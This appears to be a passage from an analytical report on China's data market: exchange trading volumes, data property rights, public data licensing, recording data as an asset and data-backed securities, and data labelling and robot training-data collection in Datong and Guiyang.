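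Exchanges handled around 20% of this trade in 2024, up from under 5% in 2021, according to the Commission, which cites Guo's February 2026 paper for the Asia Society, *Assetizing, Trading, Franchising*. CAICT puts exchange trade in 2024 at over 30 billion yuan, or about 19% of the market. Both counts include deals that the parties made privately and then registered with an exchange, so some of the rise since 2021 may come from firms filing contracts they would have signed anyway.

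The table combines turnover figures from the Commission and JETRO.

| Exchange | Turnover in 2023 (billion yuan) | Cumulative turnover (billion yuan) | Cumulative total up to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shenzhen | 5.0 | 8.4 | March 2024 |
| Guiyang | 2.0 | 4.9 | August 2024 |
| Beijing | 2.0 | 4.5 | June 2024 |
| Shanghai | 1.1 | 2.5 | June 2024 |
| Zhejiang and Hangzhou (combined) | | 6.0 | End of 2024 |
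| Zhengzhou | | 4.2 | End of 2025 |
| Guangzhou | | 2.5 | End of 2023 |

The four exchanges with annual figures had a combined turnover of about 10 billion yuan in 2023. The Commission warns that exchanges don't publish detailed totals, and that press reports often don't make clear whether a figure is annual or cumulative, or whether it includes deals that the exchange only registered. Zhengzhou's 4.2 billion yuan, for example, isn't directly comparable with Shenzhen's 5 billion, because Zhengzhou took more than three years to reach its total and Shenzhen's covers only one.

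Counting registered transactions could greatly change the reported total for Beijing's data exchange. The exchange had a cumulative turnover of 4.5 billion yuan by June 2024, but in January 2025 the Beijing Daily, cited by CAICT, put the cumulative value of its registered transactions at nearly 10 billion yuan. Either the exchange did more business in those seven months than in its first three years, or the second figure covers more kinds of deal.

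Some of the exchanges' turnover comes from products other than data. JETRO describes computing power as a speciality of the Guiyang exchange, and the Commission lists AI models among the products on sale in Zhejiang. Like the industry total, the turnover figures therefore depend on what is counted as data.

### Who buys data?

In the official survey for 2025, 11.65% of the sampled Chinese companies had bought data at some point, according to *我国数据生产总量占全球超27%* (Qiu, 2026). The share was above 30% in finance and in software and IT services. The leading internet platforms and the central state-owned enterprises spent, on average, 60 times as much on data as other firms.

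Large firms are much more likely to buy data. JETRO cites the previous year's survey, in which 66.1% of industry-leading companies had bought data. The two percentages cover different groups, so they can't be used to measure how buying changed between 2024 and 2025.

Companies' spending on data rose 22.36% in 2025, while sales of data products rose 39.8%. Every purchase is also a sale, so the two rates should be close if they cover the same market. Sales to government bodies or firms outside the sample could explain the gap. A broad definition of "data products and services" could also explain it, since a seller might count an analysis tool as a data product while its customer records the cost as software.

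None of these figures measures how much of the data went into AI. A high share of buyers are in finance, which suggests that much of the market serves older uses, such as checking borrowers. IDC's forecast of 7.8 billion yuan for AI data services in 2026 equals about 4% of a 200 billion yuan market. The two categories only partly overlap, but the comparison suggests that AI training data is still a small part of the data trade.

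### Why so little data changes hands

Buyers can't tell what a dataset is worth without seeing it, but a buyer who has seen all of it may no longer need to pay for it. Economists call this Arrow's information paradox, after Kenneth Arrow. A sample helps only if it resembles the rest of the data, and inspection alone is a poor guide to how much the data will improve a model. Sellers worry that buyers will copy the data and pass it on.

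The early exchanges did little to solve this. TechNode's *Data for sale* (2021) found one listing for mobile phone photographs of the Chinese flag, taken for AI training, and another for 20 kilobytes of companies' licence and penalty records. Both prices were negotiable. A third listing, of Covid-19 testing centres in Beijing, was free to view online. GovInsider's *How China's open data trading could power growth* attributes the failure of earlier provincial exchanges to a lack of standards for data rights, pricing and regulation.

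Despite better rules, listings on local exchanges were still often duplicated and of low quality in August 2026, according to the Commission. Poor listings drive away buyers, and firms with valuable data then have little reason to list it.

Twenty-four exchanges agreed in May 2024 to use common product names, trading procedures and security measures, and to make their systems work together. Jiangsu province is merging its exchanges into one, with a single set of rules. The Administration and the market regulator have published four model contracts, and several exchanges launched a shared price information service in 2025. Common rules make it easier to compare listings and cheaper to draw up a contract, but buyers still have to check the quality of the data.

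The large internet platforms have some of the most valuable data and are among the least willing to share it. The Commission reports that they doubt the reliability of state-led exchanges, especially after the government's crackdown on technology companies that began in 2020, and that they regard their data as a competitive advantage. An online shop's purchase records, for example, help it recommend products, which brings in more customers and more records. A rival that bought the records could copy part of that advantage, so the shop would want a price that covers the business it might lose.

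Officials hope that "trusted data spaces" will help to solve both problems. These are secure environments in which several organisations can use each other's data under agreed rules. In Graylin, Triolo and colleagues' *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, Guo describes visiting one in Shanghai that looked like an ordinary computer room with extra security. Participants build a model or product inside and take it away without seeing the original data. A hospital could let a developer train a diagnostic model this way without handing over its scans, and the developer could test whether the scans improve the model before paying in full.

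The government wants more than 100 of these spaces by 2028 and chose 63 pilot projects in July 2025. The spaces are part of a wider plan for shared data infrastructure, most of which officials hope to complete by 2029. The technology removes some of the risk of sharing data but doesn't give firms a reason to do it, and Guo found that companies were still reluctant to put their key data into the spaces. Joining can also be expensive. JETRO warns that a company may have to reorganise its own data systems first.

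### Three rights and no owner

Chinese policy avoids the question of who owns data by dividing control of it into three rights. These are the right to hold data, the right to process and use it, and the right to manage the products made from it, which includes selling them. Different organisations can have different rights in the same data.

In the toll example, a motorway operator could have the right to hold the records, and Jinrun could have the rights to process them and sell the resulting indicators. The drivers whose journeys produced the records would have none of these three rights, although privacy law still protects their personal information. The Commission expects most of the income to go to whoever collects or processes the data, at least in the short term.

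The Commission compares the system to urban land in China, which the state owns and others buy the right to use. Chinese cities have an enormous property market under this arrangement, which helps explain why officials think a data market can work without private ownership. But any number of firms can use the same toll records at once, which isn't true of a plot of land. Buyers of data therefore need contracts that specify who else may use it.

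The three rights date from the Data Twenty Articles of 2022, and companies are still unsure how to apply them. Conventus Law, a legal news service, notes that an official document of December 2024 confirmed that companies can hold rights in data they generate or lawfully obtain in their business. But CAICT wrote in October 2025 that there was still no standard precise enough for firms to apply directly when dividing the three rights. For example, if a machine maker collects readings from equipment in a customer's factory, both companies have a claim to the readings, and a firm that buys them from one may later face a complaint from the other.

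In July 2026 the Administration published trial guidelines for registering data rights. Authorised reviewers examine how an organisation collected or processed its data and can then confirm its right to hold the data, use it or manage products made from it. A certificate should reassure buyers who would otherwise have to investigate the data's history, but it is too early to know whether courts will give it much weight in disputes between firms. Companies can also register some processed datasets as intellectual property under a separate system. China IPR's *Data as intellectual property* (2026) explains that this system covers data that a company has lawfully acquired and processed by algorithm, and that has commercial value and shows intellectual input. Neither kind of registration gives anyone ownership of raw data.

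### What the law forbids

Three laws limit the transfer of data: the Cybersecurity Law of 2016, and the Data Security Law and Personal Information Protection Law, both of 2021. Regulators class some data as "important" or "core" and require special handling. Under guidelines that the Shanghai exchange issued in 2023, a seller of important data must first carry out a security assessment, agree with the buyer on each side's responsibilities, and get the regulator's consent.

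Toll records contain personal information, such as one driver's journeys, and the movements of every lorry in a province might be sensitive for national security. Sellers may struggle to tell what the rules allow, because the categories are broad and regulators have changed them. A company that earns only a modest sum from selling data may find it safest not to sell.

Officials have tried to make compliance easier without removing the restrictions. Data exchanges offer legal reviews, and free trade zones list the data that needs a security assessment before it leaves China. These lists have reduced the number of assessments, but they mainly help firms that send data abroad.

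CAICT describes a black market in personal information that persists despite strict laws. Thieves obtain the data by hacking or from employees with access to official or company records. The market estimates presumably leave out these sales, so they understate how much data is bought and sold.

### Public data

The government can release its own data, although it can't order an online shop to sell its customer records at a good price. Local authorities in China had published 478,205 open datasets on 257 platforms by 2025, according to a Fudan University count that the Commission cites. The same Fudan laboratory counted 370,320 in July 2024, so the number grew by 29% in little more than a year. The US government's site, data.gov, had 363,521 in August 2026. These counts depend on how each government divides up its records, because a city could publish its bus timetables as one dataset or as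 one per route.

Data on open government platforms has been of poor quality. The Commission reports that 85% of it was incomplete as of 2023. That figure may no longer hold, because platforms have since added many datasets, but in March 2026 JETRO found large regional differences, uneven quality and no common format. Much of the data was too basic to have commercial value.

Some open government data has still been useful. JETRO describes a company in Zhejiang province, Yuntong Shuda, that combines this data with the live positions of vehicles to adjust traffic lights, so that drivers who keep to a set speed get a series of green lights. Sixteen areas had installed the system by 2024. According to a notice from the Wenzhou city government, it improved traffic flow by more than 20% and saved commuters about 20 minutes a day. The city has an interest in the project's success, and JETRO doesn't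 explain how the savings were measured. Because trading figures exclude free data, the size of the data market understates the benefit of opening public records.

Governments also license data that is too sensitive or too costly to give away. An authorised operator processes the records and sells products based on them, as Jinrun did with the toll data. A licence can create a monopoly, because the operator may be the only firm with access. Rules from early 2025 therefore require operators to register the public data they use, and cap both their prices and their total revenue. Fujian province charges by the amount of data used, plus a fee for storage and computing, and waives the data charge for public-interest projects. Its first contracts at government-set prices, in June 2025, were worth just over a million yuan.

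Qiu reports that the volume of licensed data rose by 53.96% in 2025, compared with 31.71% for open data. Two days before the institute published its industry total in August 2026, officials announced plans to expand the national register of public data, standardise licensing and hold government departments more accountable for developing their data, according to MLex's *China to unlock government data to fuel AI, emerging industries* (2026).

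### A missing market or a system of control?

Chinese agencies present all this as building a market that private firms would not create alone. CAICT argues that data gains value when it reaches organisations that can combine it with their own, and that the state has to supply the rules and infrastructure to make this safe. The economic case for this view is reasonable, because other firms can use an existing dataset at almost no extra cost, so society loses something when useful data isn't shared. *China activates data in the national interest*, from the German research institute MERICS, calls the approach industrial policy for data. It explains that Chinese leaders regard data as partly a public good, whose benefits may not reach society without government intervention.

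The U.S.-China Commission, which Congress created to study the national security implications of trade with China, argues in an August 2026 brief that Beijing wants data for intelligence and military purposes as well as economic ones. In the Commission's view, collecting, standardising and circulating data makes it easier for the state to use. In testimony to the Commission, Cory (2026) goes further and calls Chinese data governance "a sustained, state-directed campaign to control a foundational input of the digital economy". *State-Centric Data Governance in China*, a paper from a Canadian think tank, concludes that the government has "mostly unfettered access to personal data".

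The two readings are compatible. The Data Twenty Articles, in CSET's English translation, list both national data security and sharing the gains of the digital economy among all the people among the policy's aims. The trading figures don't show which aim matters more. About four-fifths of the trade takes place outside the exchanges, so the state has not brought the market under its direct management. But the data laws give the state broad powers over private data wherever firms trade it, so it doesn't need the exchanges to get access. Model contracts and price information, however, would be of little use to an intelligence agency and make more sense as help for ordinary buyers and sellers.

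Guo's *Assetizing, Trading, Franchising* focuses more on method than motive. The title refers to three policies: letting companies treat data as an asset in their accounts, building exchanges, and licensing public data to firms. Exchanges are only one of the three, so low turnover there wouldn't mean the whole strategy had failed. Licensing may prove the most productive for AI, because the government already controls the data and no competitor has to be persuaded to share it.

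The state's many roles may discourage private sellers. Government bodies and state-owned enterprises accounted for most of the data sold on the Guiyang exchange as of 2023, and the state also writes the rules, backs the exchanges and now has its own national data company. A private firm that lists its data has to trust the government to protect its interests even when they conflict with those of a state-owned buyer or a security agency. If many firms doubt this, clearer property rights and better technology will bring only some of their data to market.

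## Company accounts: data as an asset and as collateral

Since January 2024, Finance Ministry rules have allowed Chinese companies to record some of their data as an asset, even if they never sell it. Some companies have also used data to help them borrow. Listed mainland companies had recorded only 3.8 billion yuan of data by the end of 2025, but borrowers had raised about 20 billion yuan from securities linked to data by May 2026.

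### What the rules allow

The Ministry of Finance's *Interim Provisions on Accounting Treatment Related to Enterprise Data Resources* (2023) apply ordinary accounting tests to data. According to the ministry's English summary, *Introduction to Interim Provisions on Accounting Treatment of Enterprise Data Resources* (2024), a company can record data as an asset if it legally owns or controls the data, will very probably earn money from it and can measure its cost reliably.

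A company records data that it uses itself or licenses to others as an intangible asset, like a patent, and data that it holds for sale as inventory. Both enter the accounts at cost. For purchased data, this includes the price and taxes, as well as work such as cleaning and labelling if the data is an intangible asset.

The conditions are stricter for intangible data assets that a company develops itself. The company must treat spending on early research as an immediate expense. It can record later development spending as an asset only if it can show that the project is technically feasible, that the company intends to finish it and has the resources to do so, that the data will probably bring in money, and that the spending can be measured.

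Companies can't now record as assets the data costs they expensed before 2024. A bank with 20 years of customer records therefore started with nothing on its balance sheet for its past work on them.

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission contrasts China's rules with international and US standards, under which companies expense the cost of generating data in-house. This describes usual practice well, but the Chinese and international rules differ less as written. *Other potential test cases, including data resources* (2026), a staff paper for the International Accounting Standards Board, explains that the ministry was clarifying existing Chinese standards, which are "substantially converged" with the international ones. Both set much the same conditions for recording development spending as an asset.

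Companies outside China rarely choose to record data as an asset. *Pricing the Unpriced Asset* (2026) finds that they typically expense the cost of developing it, with exceptions such as seismic surveys that a company licenses to many clients. China differs mainly because it has told companies how to record data and encouraged them to do so.

### How recording data changes profit

Suppose a firm spends 10 million yuan developing a dataset that qualifies as an intangible asset. It expects to use the dataset for five years, so it spreads the cost evenly over that time. The table compares this with expensing the whole sum at once, ignoring tax.

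| Year | Cost if expensed at once (million yuan) | Cost if spread over five years (million yuan) | Recorded value at year end if spread (million yuan) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 2 | 8 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 6 |
| 3 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| 4 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 5 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

Spreading the cost raises the firm's profit by 8 million yuan in the first year and lowers it by 2 million yuan in each of the next four, so its total profit over the five years is the same. The firm pays out 10 million yuan in cash either way.

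Spreading the cost also makes the firm look less indebted. If it has 100 million yuan of other assets and 70 million of debt, recording the dataset as an asset lowers its debt-to-asset ratio at the end of the first year from 70% to 65%.

The effect on assets can last longer than the effect on profit. If the firm spends 10 million yuan on a new dataset every year, by the fifth year it charges 2 million yuan for each of five datasets, or 10 million yuan in total, so its profit is the same as if it had expensed everything. But its balance sheet will include 20 million yuan of data for as long as the spending continues.

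### How much data have companies recorded?

Few companies have recorded data as an asset in their accounts, and most of those have recorded only small amounts. In early 2024, 25 listed companies declared data assets totaling 1.5 billion yuan, and seven of them then issued corrections (Wang, 2024, *Chinese Listed Firms Include Data Assets in Financial Reports for First Time*).

By December 2025, 136 of more than 5,000 listed mainland companies had recorded data worth a total of 3.79 billion yuan on their balance sheets. The figures come from a report by the Shanghai Advanced Institute of Finance, a business school, summarised in the Securities Times' *136家A股公司数据资源入表金额37.86亿元* (2026). The three national telecoms operators accounted for 2.1 billion yuan, or 55% of the total, and the other 133 companies averaged less than 13 million yuan each. Of the 136 companies, 128 had recorded data as intangible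 assets, which suggests that they meant to use or license it.

The Securities Times' *超130家A股公司参与数据资产入表* (2026) gives a slightly lower total of 3.47 billion yuan at more than 130 companies for the first three quarters of 2026, and describes this as strong growth on the same period of 2025. The total comes from another data provider and may cover different companies, so it isn't good evidence of a fall since December.

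The business school also found that 417 unlisted organisations had recorded data as an asset by March 2026, and 337 of them were local state-owned enterprises. The Commission points out that such firms often test new policies for the government, and that these had an incentive to make their debts look smaller relative to their assets.

The 3.79 billion yuan of recorded data assets equals less than 0.06% of the data industry's 6.78 trillion yuan of output, but the gap doesn't show that the industry total is wrong, because the two figures measure different things. Output is a year's sales, while the recorded assets are the cost, not yet charged as an expense, of data that some companies still hold. They leave out research, most work done before 2024 and anything that failed the accounting tests. A cloud provider can also sell billions of yuan of services without recording any data of its own.

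The recorded total is an equally poor measure of how much companies invest in data. Zhu and colleagues estimate that companies invested more than 300 times that amount in 2022 alone. But the small total shows that the accounting rules have had little direct effect on most companies' balance sheets.

Company accounts don't show how much of the recorded data is useful for AI. Companies must separate purchased data from data they developed themselves, but they don't have to separate training data from other data, such as customer records.

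### Why cost is a poor guide to value

A dataset's cost can be far above or below its value. Motorway toll records cost little to collect because the operator needs them to charge drivers, yet a bank may pay well for indicators based on them. Another company may spend 10 million yuan labelling photographs for an AI model and find a year later that newer models no longer need them. It should then write down the asset, but may be slow to notice or admit the loss.

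Estimating a dataset's useful life is also difficult. Under the rules, companies should consider how often the data needs updating and what competing products exist. But accountants and companies told the IASB's staff that many datasets change continually and have several uses. Studies cited by the staff found that about a quarter of the listed companies with intangible data assets in 2024 later changed the amount they had reported.

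The alternatives to valuing data at cost also have problems. An appraiser can estimate the income a dataset will bring in, but the result depends heavily on the assumptions. With a discount rate of 10%, a dataset that earns 3 million yuan a year is worth 11.4 million yuan if it stays useful for five years, but only 5.2 million if it becomes obsolete after two. The appraiser could instead use the prices of similar datasets, but there are few comparable sales. Li Yongzhuo, a lawyer at the Shengting firm, explains in Caixin's *China’s Rush to Financialize Data Runs Ahead of the Market* (2026) that companies often keep their most valuable data to themselves.

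### Borrowing against data

Banks have been cautious about lending against data because they don't know what they could sell it for if a borrower defaulted. Sheng Jing, who works on data assets at the Beijing data exchange, told Caixin that after making a loan, banks also have few ways to check whether the data is still relevant or whether the borrower has transferred it elsewhere.

The unlisted organisations in the business school's count had obtained 2.09 billion yuan of financing, an average of 5 million yuan each. The total includes bank credit lines and data contributed to a company as capital. The business school describes bank loans supported by data as the main type of financing. In December 2026 the Securities Times reported that most banks were still waiting to see how such lending developed.

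Borrowers raised much more through asset-backed securities. In an ordinary deal, a company transfers assets that produce regular income, such as car loans, to a separate legal entity. The entity sells securities to investors and repays them mainly from that income. A data-backed security could work the same way if many customers paid to use a dataset.

Most Chinese deals worked differently. One intermediary advertised a plan for ten local-government companies in the same region to raise 50 million to 100 million yuan each. A trust company would lend them the money for two or three years, with their data as security. Investors in such a deal depend on the companies to repay their loans, whether or not the data earns anything. Caixin reports that the first widely recognised data-backed security had the top credit rating largely because China Zheshang Bank guaranteed it.

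The table gives figures from Caixin's *China Halts Data-Backed Securities to Curb Local Debt Arbitrage* (2026), published on 5 June.

| | 2025 | 2026, to early June |
|---|---|---|
| Securities issued | 11 | 21 |
| Amount raised (billion yuan) | 4.59 | 15.4 |
| Applications accepted by exchanges | 48 | 206 |
| Planned issues in those applications (billion yuan) | 101.14 | 414.33 |

The issues planned for 2026 were worth about twice China's annual trade in data and more than 100 times the value of all the data that listed companies had recorded. These comparisons are rough because many of the borrowers were unlisted and many of the planned securities might never have been issued. Even so, it is hard to see how income from data could have repaid borrowing on that scale. Some companies had put data into these deals before properly recording it in their accounts.

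One deal came closer to the original idea. According to the Commission, an issuer raised 532 million yuan in May 2026 in the first part of a securitisation that relied only on data assets for repayment. This is the best evidence so far that a dataset's income can support a security. But a state-owned financial company guaranteed the deal, which protected investors if the income fell short. The deal also made up less than 3% of the 20 billion yuan raised by then.

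### Why regulators stopped the deals

The main borrowers were local-government financing vehicles, companies that local authorities use to borrow outside their official budgets for roads, housing and other projects. The Commission cites an International Monetary Fund estimate that such "hidden debt" reached 41% of China's GDP in 2024. The central government has been trying to reduce it for years.

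In late April 2026 the Shanghai and Shenzhen stock exchanges tightened their bond rules for local government financing vehicles. These companies now had to show an average return on assets above 1% and positive operating cash flow, according to Caixin's *Stricter Bond Reviews Squeeze China's Local Government Financing Vehicles* (2026). Data-backed securities offered a way around the limits, and demand was so strong that municipal guarantee companies in some cities used up their quotas.

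In April the exchanges asked underwriters to limit applications, with little success. In May the research institute of the National Audit Office warned of distorted data prices and gaps in the law. On 3 June the exchanges told underwriters to stop applying. According to Caixin's *数据资产ABS被暂停 城投套利融资受质疑* (2026), the halt also held up deals that had passed review but lacked final approval, and those with final approval might have to wait before going on sale.

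People in the industry said that regulators were correcting the practice of labelling ordinary debt as data-backed and had not rejected data-backed securities altogether (每日经济新闻's *数据资产ABS申报收紧 严防城投变相“假融资”* (2026)). That fits how most of the deals were structured. If they are right, securities that can be repaid from real data income may eventually return.

As of early December 2026, there were no known reports that regulators had lifted the halt. In July the Shanghai exchange tightened its general rules for asset-backed securities, requiring managers and intermediaries to do more to verify that the income behind a security is independent. The Shanghai Stock Exchange's *SSE Revises the Guideline on Major Categories of Underlying Assets* (2026) doesn't mention data assets, but the stricter checks would address the main weakness of the earlier deals. Lei Wenlan, a bond analyst at the investment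 bank CICC, said in December that restrictions on data-backed securities might tighten. Lei expects lending against data to grow mainly through government-supported pilots.

The episode is also weak evidence of investment in AI. Caixin found that local-government companies were more active in this market than technology firms whose business is data. Money raised to repay old debts doesn't produce new training data, although lawyers' and appraisers' fees from the deals may have added to the data industry's output.

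### Do the rules lead companies to look after their data?

Supporters of the rules argue that companies take better care of what they have to account for. The Commission mentions this as a theory but gives no evidence that it has happened. Ouyang Rihui, an economist at the Central University of Finance and Economics in Beijing, argues more specifically in the Securities Times that a company has to list its data and put its data management in order before it can record the data in its accounts, which can cut costs and help it use AI. He says some listed companies now connect this work with selling data products and supplying training data for AI models.

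A failed attempt in Zhejiang province gives the argument some support. A local-government company wanted to record data from its car parks, including traffic flows and payments, as an asset and use it to raise money. The plan stalled almost immediately at the legal compliance stage. Li says many companies have collected operating data for years without the controls that a financial asset requires. Trying to record the data as an asset can expose this problem, but an ordinary data audit could expose it just as well without putting a price on the data.

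Critics argue that the rules make balance sheets look stronger than they are. Spreading the cost of data over time raises early profits and adds assets that are hard to sell, and the Commission believes that companies recorded data partly to appear financially stronger. The effect is small for most listed companies, since data averaged 1% to 2% of total assets among those that recorded it in 2024. It matters more for a heavily indebted firm trying to meet a lender's limit. Auditors and stock exchanges have since become stricter, and Ouyang says companies now take more care to prove where their data came from and what it cost.

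Many of the investors and analysts whose views reached the IASB's staff didn't want more such assets on balance sheets. They wanted companies to explain how they use data, how much they spend on it and how far they control it, though some investors accepted that companies might have to keep some of this information secret for commercial reasons. The Chinese rules invite companies to disclose much of what these investors and analysts wanted voluntarily, even for data they haven't recorded as assets.

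## Case reports: labelling centres, robot training data and power plants

Company accounts show what data cost, but not whether it improved an AI system. Case reports offer better evidence of that because they trace particular data from collection to use. Chinese officials and media have publicised a labelling centre in Datong, a robot data company in Guiyang and a power company on the Wujiang River. Of the three, only the power company has reported a measured improvement in its AI models.

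### What data labellers do

Datong is a coal city in the northern province of Shanxi. In May 2024 the National Data Administration named it one of seven national bases for data labelling, according to CAICT's *数据标注产业发展研究报告* (2025), which the Administration supervised.

For a self-driving car, the raw data is often a point cloud, a three-dimensional picture made up of the points where a laser scanner's beam hit something. An article on the news site Huanqiu describes Peng Yadong, a labeller in Guiyang, dragging boxes around the cars, pedestrians and stone bollards in such pictures. The developer then trains a model on the labelled pictures to find these objects on unfamiliar roads. If labellers often miss bollards, the model may miss them too.

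The table gives examples of the main kinds of labelling that CAICT describes.

| Data | Typical task | Typical use |
|---|---|---|
| Text | Marking names, topics or the writer's mood | Customer service, medical records |
| Images | Drawing boxes around objects or tracing their outlines | Face recognition, medical scans |
| Speech | Splitting up recordings and transcribing them | Speech recognition |
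| Video | Following an object from frame to frame | Recognising behaviour |
| Point clouds | Placing boxes around objects in three dimensions | Self-driving cars, drones |
| Robot data | Matching camera images with joint positions and a spoken or written instruction | Robots |

An AI developer usually orders labelled data from a platform company, which plans the work and supplies the software. The platform company often passes the labelling to a firm with a large workforce. Wang and colleagues describe two ways for a city to enter this trade. It can use cheap labour to label general data in bulk, or experts to label data from a particular industry, such as medicine.

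### How many people label data in Datong?

Datong's best-known figure is 30,000 jobs, but the sources don't all count the same thing.

| Source | Firms | Number | What the number covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| China Daily's *Datong* (2025) | 67 | over 30,000 | Jobs at "call and annotation companies" |
| Wang and colleagues | 67 | nearly 30,000 | Cumulative job placements |
| Datong's five-year plan (2026) | 71 | over 30,000 | Labelling workers the city has "cultivated" |

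Wang and colleagues count placements, so a position that three people filled in turn could add three to the total. The firms also do more than label data. In 2022, JD Logistics, a delivery company and one of the best-known companies on the list, was planning more "data call" positions in the city, presumably call-centre jobs, according to China Daily's *Datong city expands big data service sector* (2022). In its plan for the data industry (2024), Datong also aims to use the labelling base to attract call centres and online retailers.

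Datong's output suggests that far fewer than 30,000 people there label data full-time. Wang and colleagues put the city's output from labelling and related work at more than 790 million yuan. If 30,000 people produced this in a year, each would account for about 26,000 yuan, or 2,200 yuan a month, which would have to cover wages, rent, equipment and profit. CAICT reports 58,000 workers and more than 8.3 billion yuan of output across all seven bases, or about 143,000 yuan per worker. At that rate, Datong's output would need only about 5,500 people.

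Chen Fanyi (2025), a reporter for the city media group in Zigong, Sichuan province, writes that firms at the city's labelling base had signed up to provide 6,000 positions and employed more than 1,800 people. Chen also reports that the base had "driven" more than 5,000 jobs, an official term that usually includes jobs a project supports elsewhere. The base's output was 150 million yuan, or about 83,000 yuan per person employed. At that rate, Datong would need about 9,500 people to produce its output. Both estimates for Datong are rough, but they suggest that the city's figure of 30,000 consists mostly of past placements and other kinds of work.

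Wang and colleagues don't report what labellers earn. Under a Datong employment scheme from December 2024, people who have worked in AI in the city for at least three months can claim a supplement of 800 yuan a month, rising to 1,000 yuan after a year, for up to 24 months. Those with a college education or a recognised digital skills certificate can also claim 200 or 300 yuan a month towards rent. If 30,000 people each claimed 800 yuan a month for a year, the city would pay out 288 million yuan, more than a third of the trade's reported output. Employers have to submit contracts, social insurance records and pay records with the claims, so the city should be able to publish how many people are currently employed.

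Global Times reported in 2024 that a smaller labelling centre, at an industrial park in Wuzhong in the north-western region of Ningxia, employed 600 local people, many of whom had worked in delivery, hotels or catering. More than 90% had a college education, and 62% were aged 16 to 24. Labelling may well be better for them than the alternatives, even if it pays modestly.

### AI is taking over the simplest labelling

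The models that labellers help to train can do some of the labelling. Usually, a model draws the boxes first and a person corrects them. CAICT reports that SenseTime, a Chinese AI company, uses large models to label recordings from road tests automatically. As of August 2025, CAICT still described most labelling as manual and found that complex or very precise tasks needed human checks even when software labelled the data first.

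According to CAICT, automated production lines can make labelling three to five times as efficient. If this applied to all its work, a labelling centre with 30,000 full-time workers could need only 6,000 to 10,000, unless demand grew. The government wants the labelling industry to grow by more than 20% a year until 2027. At 20% a year, output takes six years to triple and almost nine to grow fivefold, so the simplest jobs might still disappear if automation arrived quickly.

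Other labelling work is becoming more skilled. When developers train a language model on human preferences, labellers rank several answers and may have to recognise a flawed legal argument or an unsafe medical recommendation. CAICT also argues that DeepSeek's methods reduce the need for traditional labelling. DeepSeek generated much of its training data automatically and used about 600,000 reasoning examples, three times the number of other examples. A worker who draws boxes around cars can't easily switch to checking mathematical reasoning.

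Datong is preparing for automation while trying to create more jobs. Its 2024 plan set a target of 35,000 workers within three years and at least 27 more labelling firms. The five-year plan of June 2026 supports labelling by large models, with both people and software checking the results, and calls for more call-centre and content moderation work. The city opened a vocational college for data technology in May 2025, according to China Daily. Datong will probably need to train people for more specialised work than drawing boxes, because cheap labour is a weak advantage once software can do the same job.

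### A small market with many cities competing for it

IDC forecasts that China's entire AI data services market will be worth just over 7.8 billion yuan in 2026, yet the seven labelling bases alone had reported more than 8.3 billion yuan of output by August 2025. The two figures must cover different things. The bases report "labelling-related" output, which may include call centres and software. They may also count the same work twice, once at the platform company and again at the labour firm it pays.

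Changsha, another of the seven bases, wants its data-related industries to exceed 10 billion yuan by the end of 2026. That target covers more than labelling, but it is larger than IDC's forecast for AI data services in the whole country. CAICT counts more than 20 provinces and cities developing labelling, and Henan province has named seven trial areas of its own. These plans can't all succeed if they depend mainly on the same customers. Wang and colleagues warn that local plans for the data industry are already very similar and give cities no distinct advantage.

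Labelled data can be important to AI even though the market for it is small. Labelling can be cheap because wages are low, and a developer can use the same labelled pictures to train several models. But labelling can account for only a tiny part of the data industry's growth. Even a doubling of the market that IDC forecasts would add less than 1% of the 0.92 trillion yuan by which the industry grew in 2025.

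Datong has reported much more about jobs than about the quality of its data. China Daily credits the city with 316 high-quality datasets in seven industries, but that count doesn't show whether the datasets improved any model.

### Guiyang: recording chores for robots

In a flat in Guiyang, 21-year-old Wang Junbao records training data for robots by wearing a camera headset while he tidies up and washes dishes, Xinhua reports in *China promotes coordinated development of data industry, artificial intelligence*. He joined his employer, Shanghai Benyuan Digital Technology, in June 2026 after a three-month internship. Benyuan also employs Peng, the labeller who draws boxes around cars and bollards.

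Robots need such recordings because the web has little data on physical work. Language models can be trained on text that people wrote for other reasons, but few people have recorded how they grip a wet plate. Online videos of cooking and cleaning help somewhat, but they are often filmed from across the room, with the hands hidden and no measurement of force. A headset camera records the task from roughly the position of a robot's camera.

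CAICT lists three elements of robot training data: images, the state of the robot's body, such as the angles of its joints, and an instruction in words. A recording of a person supplies only the images directly. A developer can turn it into a training example in several steps:

1. Workers or software cut the recording into short clips of single actions and discard those in which the hands are out of view.
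2. A labeller describes each clip, for example "put the plate in the rack".
3. Software estimates where the hands and fingers are in each frame, or a glove with sensors measures this during the recording.
4. Another program converts the hand movements into movements that a particular robot can make.
5. The model learns to predict the next movement from the image and the instruction.

The fourth step is difficult because a robot may have two fingers instead of five and an arm that bends in different places, so a grip that works for Wang may be impossible for the robot. The recording also doesn't show how hard he squeezes. Alternatively, a person can steer a real robot by remote control while a computer records how its joints move. State-backed robot training centres in cities such as Shanghai collect data this way. This avoids the conversion, but each operator needs a robot, whereas a headset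 can be used in any kitchen.

Simulation can replace part of this work. Thousands of virtual robots can practise at once, faster than in real time, while the simulator tracks the exact position of every object. This suits walking and other movements that depend mainly on rigid bodies and well-understood forces. Washing up is harder to simulate because water, foam, cloth and slippery plates behave in complicated ways. A model that relies on errors in the simulator will fail in a real sink. Developers can combine recordings, which show the model how people do a task, with simulation, which lets it practise variations.

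Duan Annan, general manager of Benyuan's Guiyang branch, told Xinhua that data from real scenes, interactions and movements is the main bottleneck in putting robot models to use. Benyuan sells such data, so Duan has a commercial interest in that view, but the claim is plausible for household work, where simulators are weakest.

The branch opened in July 2025. It had 300 staff by early 2026, when its then general manager told Huanqiu that the team would exceed 1,000 that year. In August Benyuan had 400 on-site staff in Guiyang and 800 collectors around the country, so the team had passed 1,000 only if it includes the collectors.

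The company reports more than 100,000 hours of usable recordings. That is 125 hours for each of the 800 collectors, or about three weeks of full-time work, so the figure is believable. At about 2 gigabytes an hour for high-definition video, the recordings would take up 200 terabytes, or about 0.01% of the volume of China's official high-quality datasets. Hours are a better measure than bytes here, but variety also matters, because a robot trained on a hundred hours of recordings from one kitchen may still be unable to open the cupboards in another.

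Demand for these recordings comes largely from AI developers who are still working on their robots. An IDC forecast for robot hands suggests that the market is at an early stage. It expects manufacturers to ship about 25,000 hands worldwide in 2026, excluding those that companies make for their own robots. IDC lists collecting robot training data as one of the main sources of demand for the hands and describes industrial use as still exploratory.

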